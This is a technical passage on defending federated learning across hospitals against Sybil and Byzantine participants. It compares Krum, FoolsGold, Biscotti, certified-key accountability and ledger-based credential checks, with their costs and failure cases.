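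Krum favours updates that have close neighbours, whereas FoolsGold penalises them. As a result, in the hospital experiment, identical Sybils defeated Krum at 50% but had no effect on FoolsGold even at 60%. FoolsGold also scored 0.892 against label-flipping Sybils at 50%.

Noisy Sybils defeated FoolsGold when they made up a third of the participants. The expected similarity between two Sybils was 0.5, lower than the similarity between honest hospitals, so FoolsGold penalised the hospitals. By round 26 the Sybils had all the weight, and the final AUC was 0.464. With less noise, Krum and FoolsGold both withstood the attack when Sybils were half of the participants. An attacker therefore has to know which rule the server uses before choosing how much noise to add.

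The version in this test left out an optional part of FoolsGold that gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. Fung and colleagues had found that this part stops Sybils from disguising themselves with noise in unimportant parameters. They also found that Sybils can get around it by sending harmful updates only when their similarity is low enough. In one setting of this attack, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest participant who opposed it.

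A lone attacker is also a problem for FoolsGold, because there is no other attacker for it to resemble. Fung and colleagues therefore added Multi-Krum with f = 1 to FoolsGold. In their test, Multi-Krum stopped the single attacker and FoolsGold stopped a group of five Sybils, but neither method alone stopped both.

FoolsGold needs no credentials and no estimate of the number of attackers. Fung and colleagues assume that an attacker can get past any account verification, either by creating accounts or by taking over honest ones. But the server must see individual updates, which rules out encryption methods that reveal only their sum. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of participants, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adds that storing the models takes a lot of memory.

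### Biscotti: giving influence to past contributors

*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) limits Sybils by using stake, a score that grows as participants contribute to training. The system has no central server. Committees of participants run each round, and those with more stake are more likely to serve on them. A new identity has no stake of its own, so registering many identities does not give an attacker control of the committees.

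In each round, the members of one committee run Multi-Krum on the updates they receive. An update reaches the model only if a majority of the committee approves it. Another committee then adds up the approved updates without seeing them individually.

Multi-Krum treats every update equally, regardless of stake, so it can fail if Sybils send most of the updates, even if the whole committee is honest. Shayan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the adversary controls at most 30% of the participants and that honest participants hold more than 70% of the stake. In their test with 100 participants, 30 of whom had mislabelled data, the final model was as good as one trained without an attack.

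Attackers with 30% of the stake have a majority on a randomly drawn committee of three about 22% of the time. Training was slower with a committee of that size because attackers often approved each other's updates. A committee of 26 reduced the chance of an attacker majority to below 1%, and the model then learned as quickly as it did without an attack.

Biscotti took 267 minutes to train a simple MNIST model with 200 participants, compared with 21 minutes for ordinary federated learning. It also needs a trusted authority to distribute the participants' public keys and initial stake. Its most serious weakness is that an attacker can behave honestly, accumulate stake, and then turn malicious. Shayan and colleagues left this problem for later work. An issuer who checks licences avoids it, because a hospital's influence does not depend on its past behaviour.

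### Certified keys and provable offences

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) combines Multi-Krum with certified keys in a system that also has no central server. Every participant signs its updates, and every computer collects all of them and runs Multi-Krum itself. The system relies on the certificates alone to keep Sybils out.

This design bans a participant only for signing two different updates for the same round. The two signatures are proof that anyone can verify, and every honest computer that receives them permanently excludes the participant. An honest hospital with unusual patients therefore can't be banned by mistake, as it could be if the server banned participants for high Krum scores. But the rule does not catch insiders who send one harmful update per round, because a single update doesn't prove misconduct, so only Multi-Krum limits the damage they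 do.

When many computers each run Krum and two updates have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can make the computers select different updates. Gillespie solved this by using whole-number arithmetic. In a prototype with ten computers, three of them Byzantine, all the honest computers produced identical results once they had received the same messages. The tests did not measure speed.

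### What the check costs

Recording a digest took about 0.05 seconds on a local test ledger, which is 1% of the five seconds that a hospital needed for training in each round. The fee does not depend on the size of the model, because the ledger stores only the digest. It depends heavily on which ledger the hospitals use. Tertulino and colleagues compared Ethereum's main network with a rollup, a service that processes transactions separately and posts a compressed record to the main network:

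| | Ethereum main network | Rollup |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for one round with ten hospitals | $28 | $0.14 |
| Fee for 100 rounds | $2,812 | $14 |
| Typical time to confirm one digest on a test network | 10.6 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

These fee estimates assume a price of $3,000 for one unit of Ethereum's currency. The rollup figures leave out the cost of posting data to the main network.

The hospitals could keep Sybils out without a ledger if the issuer signed ordinary digital certificates and the server accepted updates only from computers that present one. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this would exclude Sybils just as well, with almost no overhead. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar combination of identity checks, certificates and immediate revocation in systems run by a central authority. The ledger adds a record that every hospital can inspect,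 which is worthwhile only if the hospitals do not trust a single operator to keep one.

### Corrupt issuers and stolen credentials

A corrupt or careless issuer can make the Sybil attack possible again by certifying hospitals that do not exist. The registry will accept them because their credentials are valid. The ledger makes every authorisation public, so other members can notice an unfamiliar hospital, but only after it has joined.

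The check allows lower settings, which leave less room for such a failure. With ten real hospitals, Krum can in principle tolerate up to seven false ones if the operator sets f = 7. If the operator trusts the issuer and sets f = 2, Krum loses its guarantee as soon as the issuer certifies a third false hospital. Trimmed Mean with k = 2 has the same limit.

A stolen credential does less damage, because it gives the thief one identity instead of an unlimited supply. The thief also needs the hospital's secret key, since the credential is public. With both, the thief can do whatever an insider can. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, the issuer can revoke the credential, and the registry will then reject any later digest. An update that the registry has already admitted stays in that round's result. The issuer can later give the hospital a new credential.

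Theft is more harmful in Gillespie's system. A thief can sign two different updates with the stolen key, and the system treats this as proof against the hospital and permanently excludes it. The hospital can return only if the authority that manages the certificates gives it a new key.
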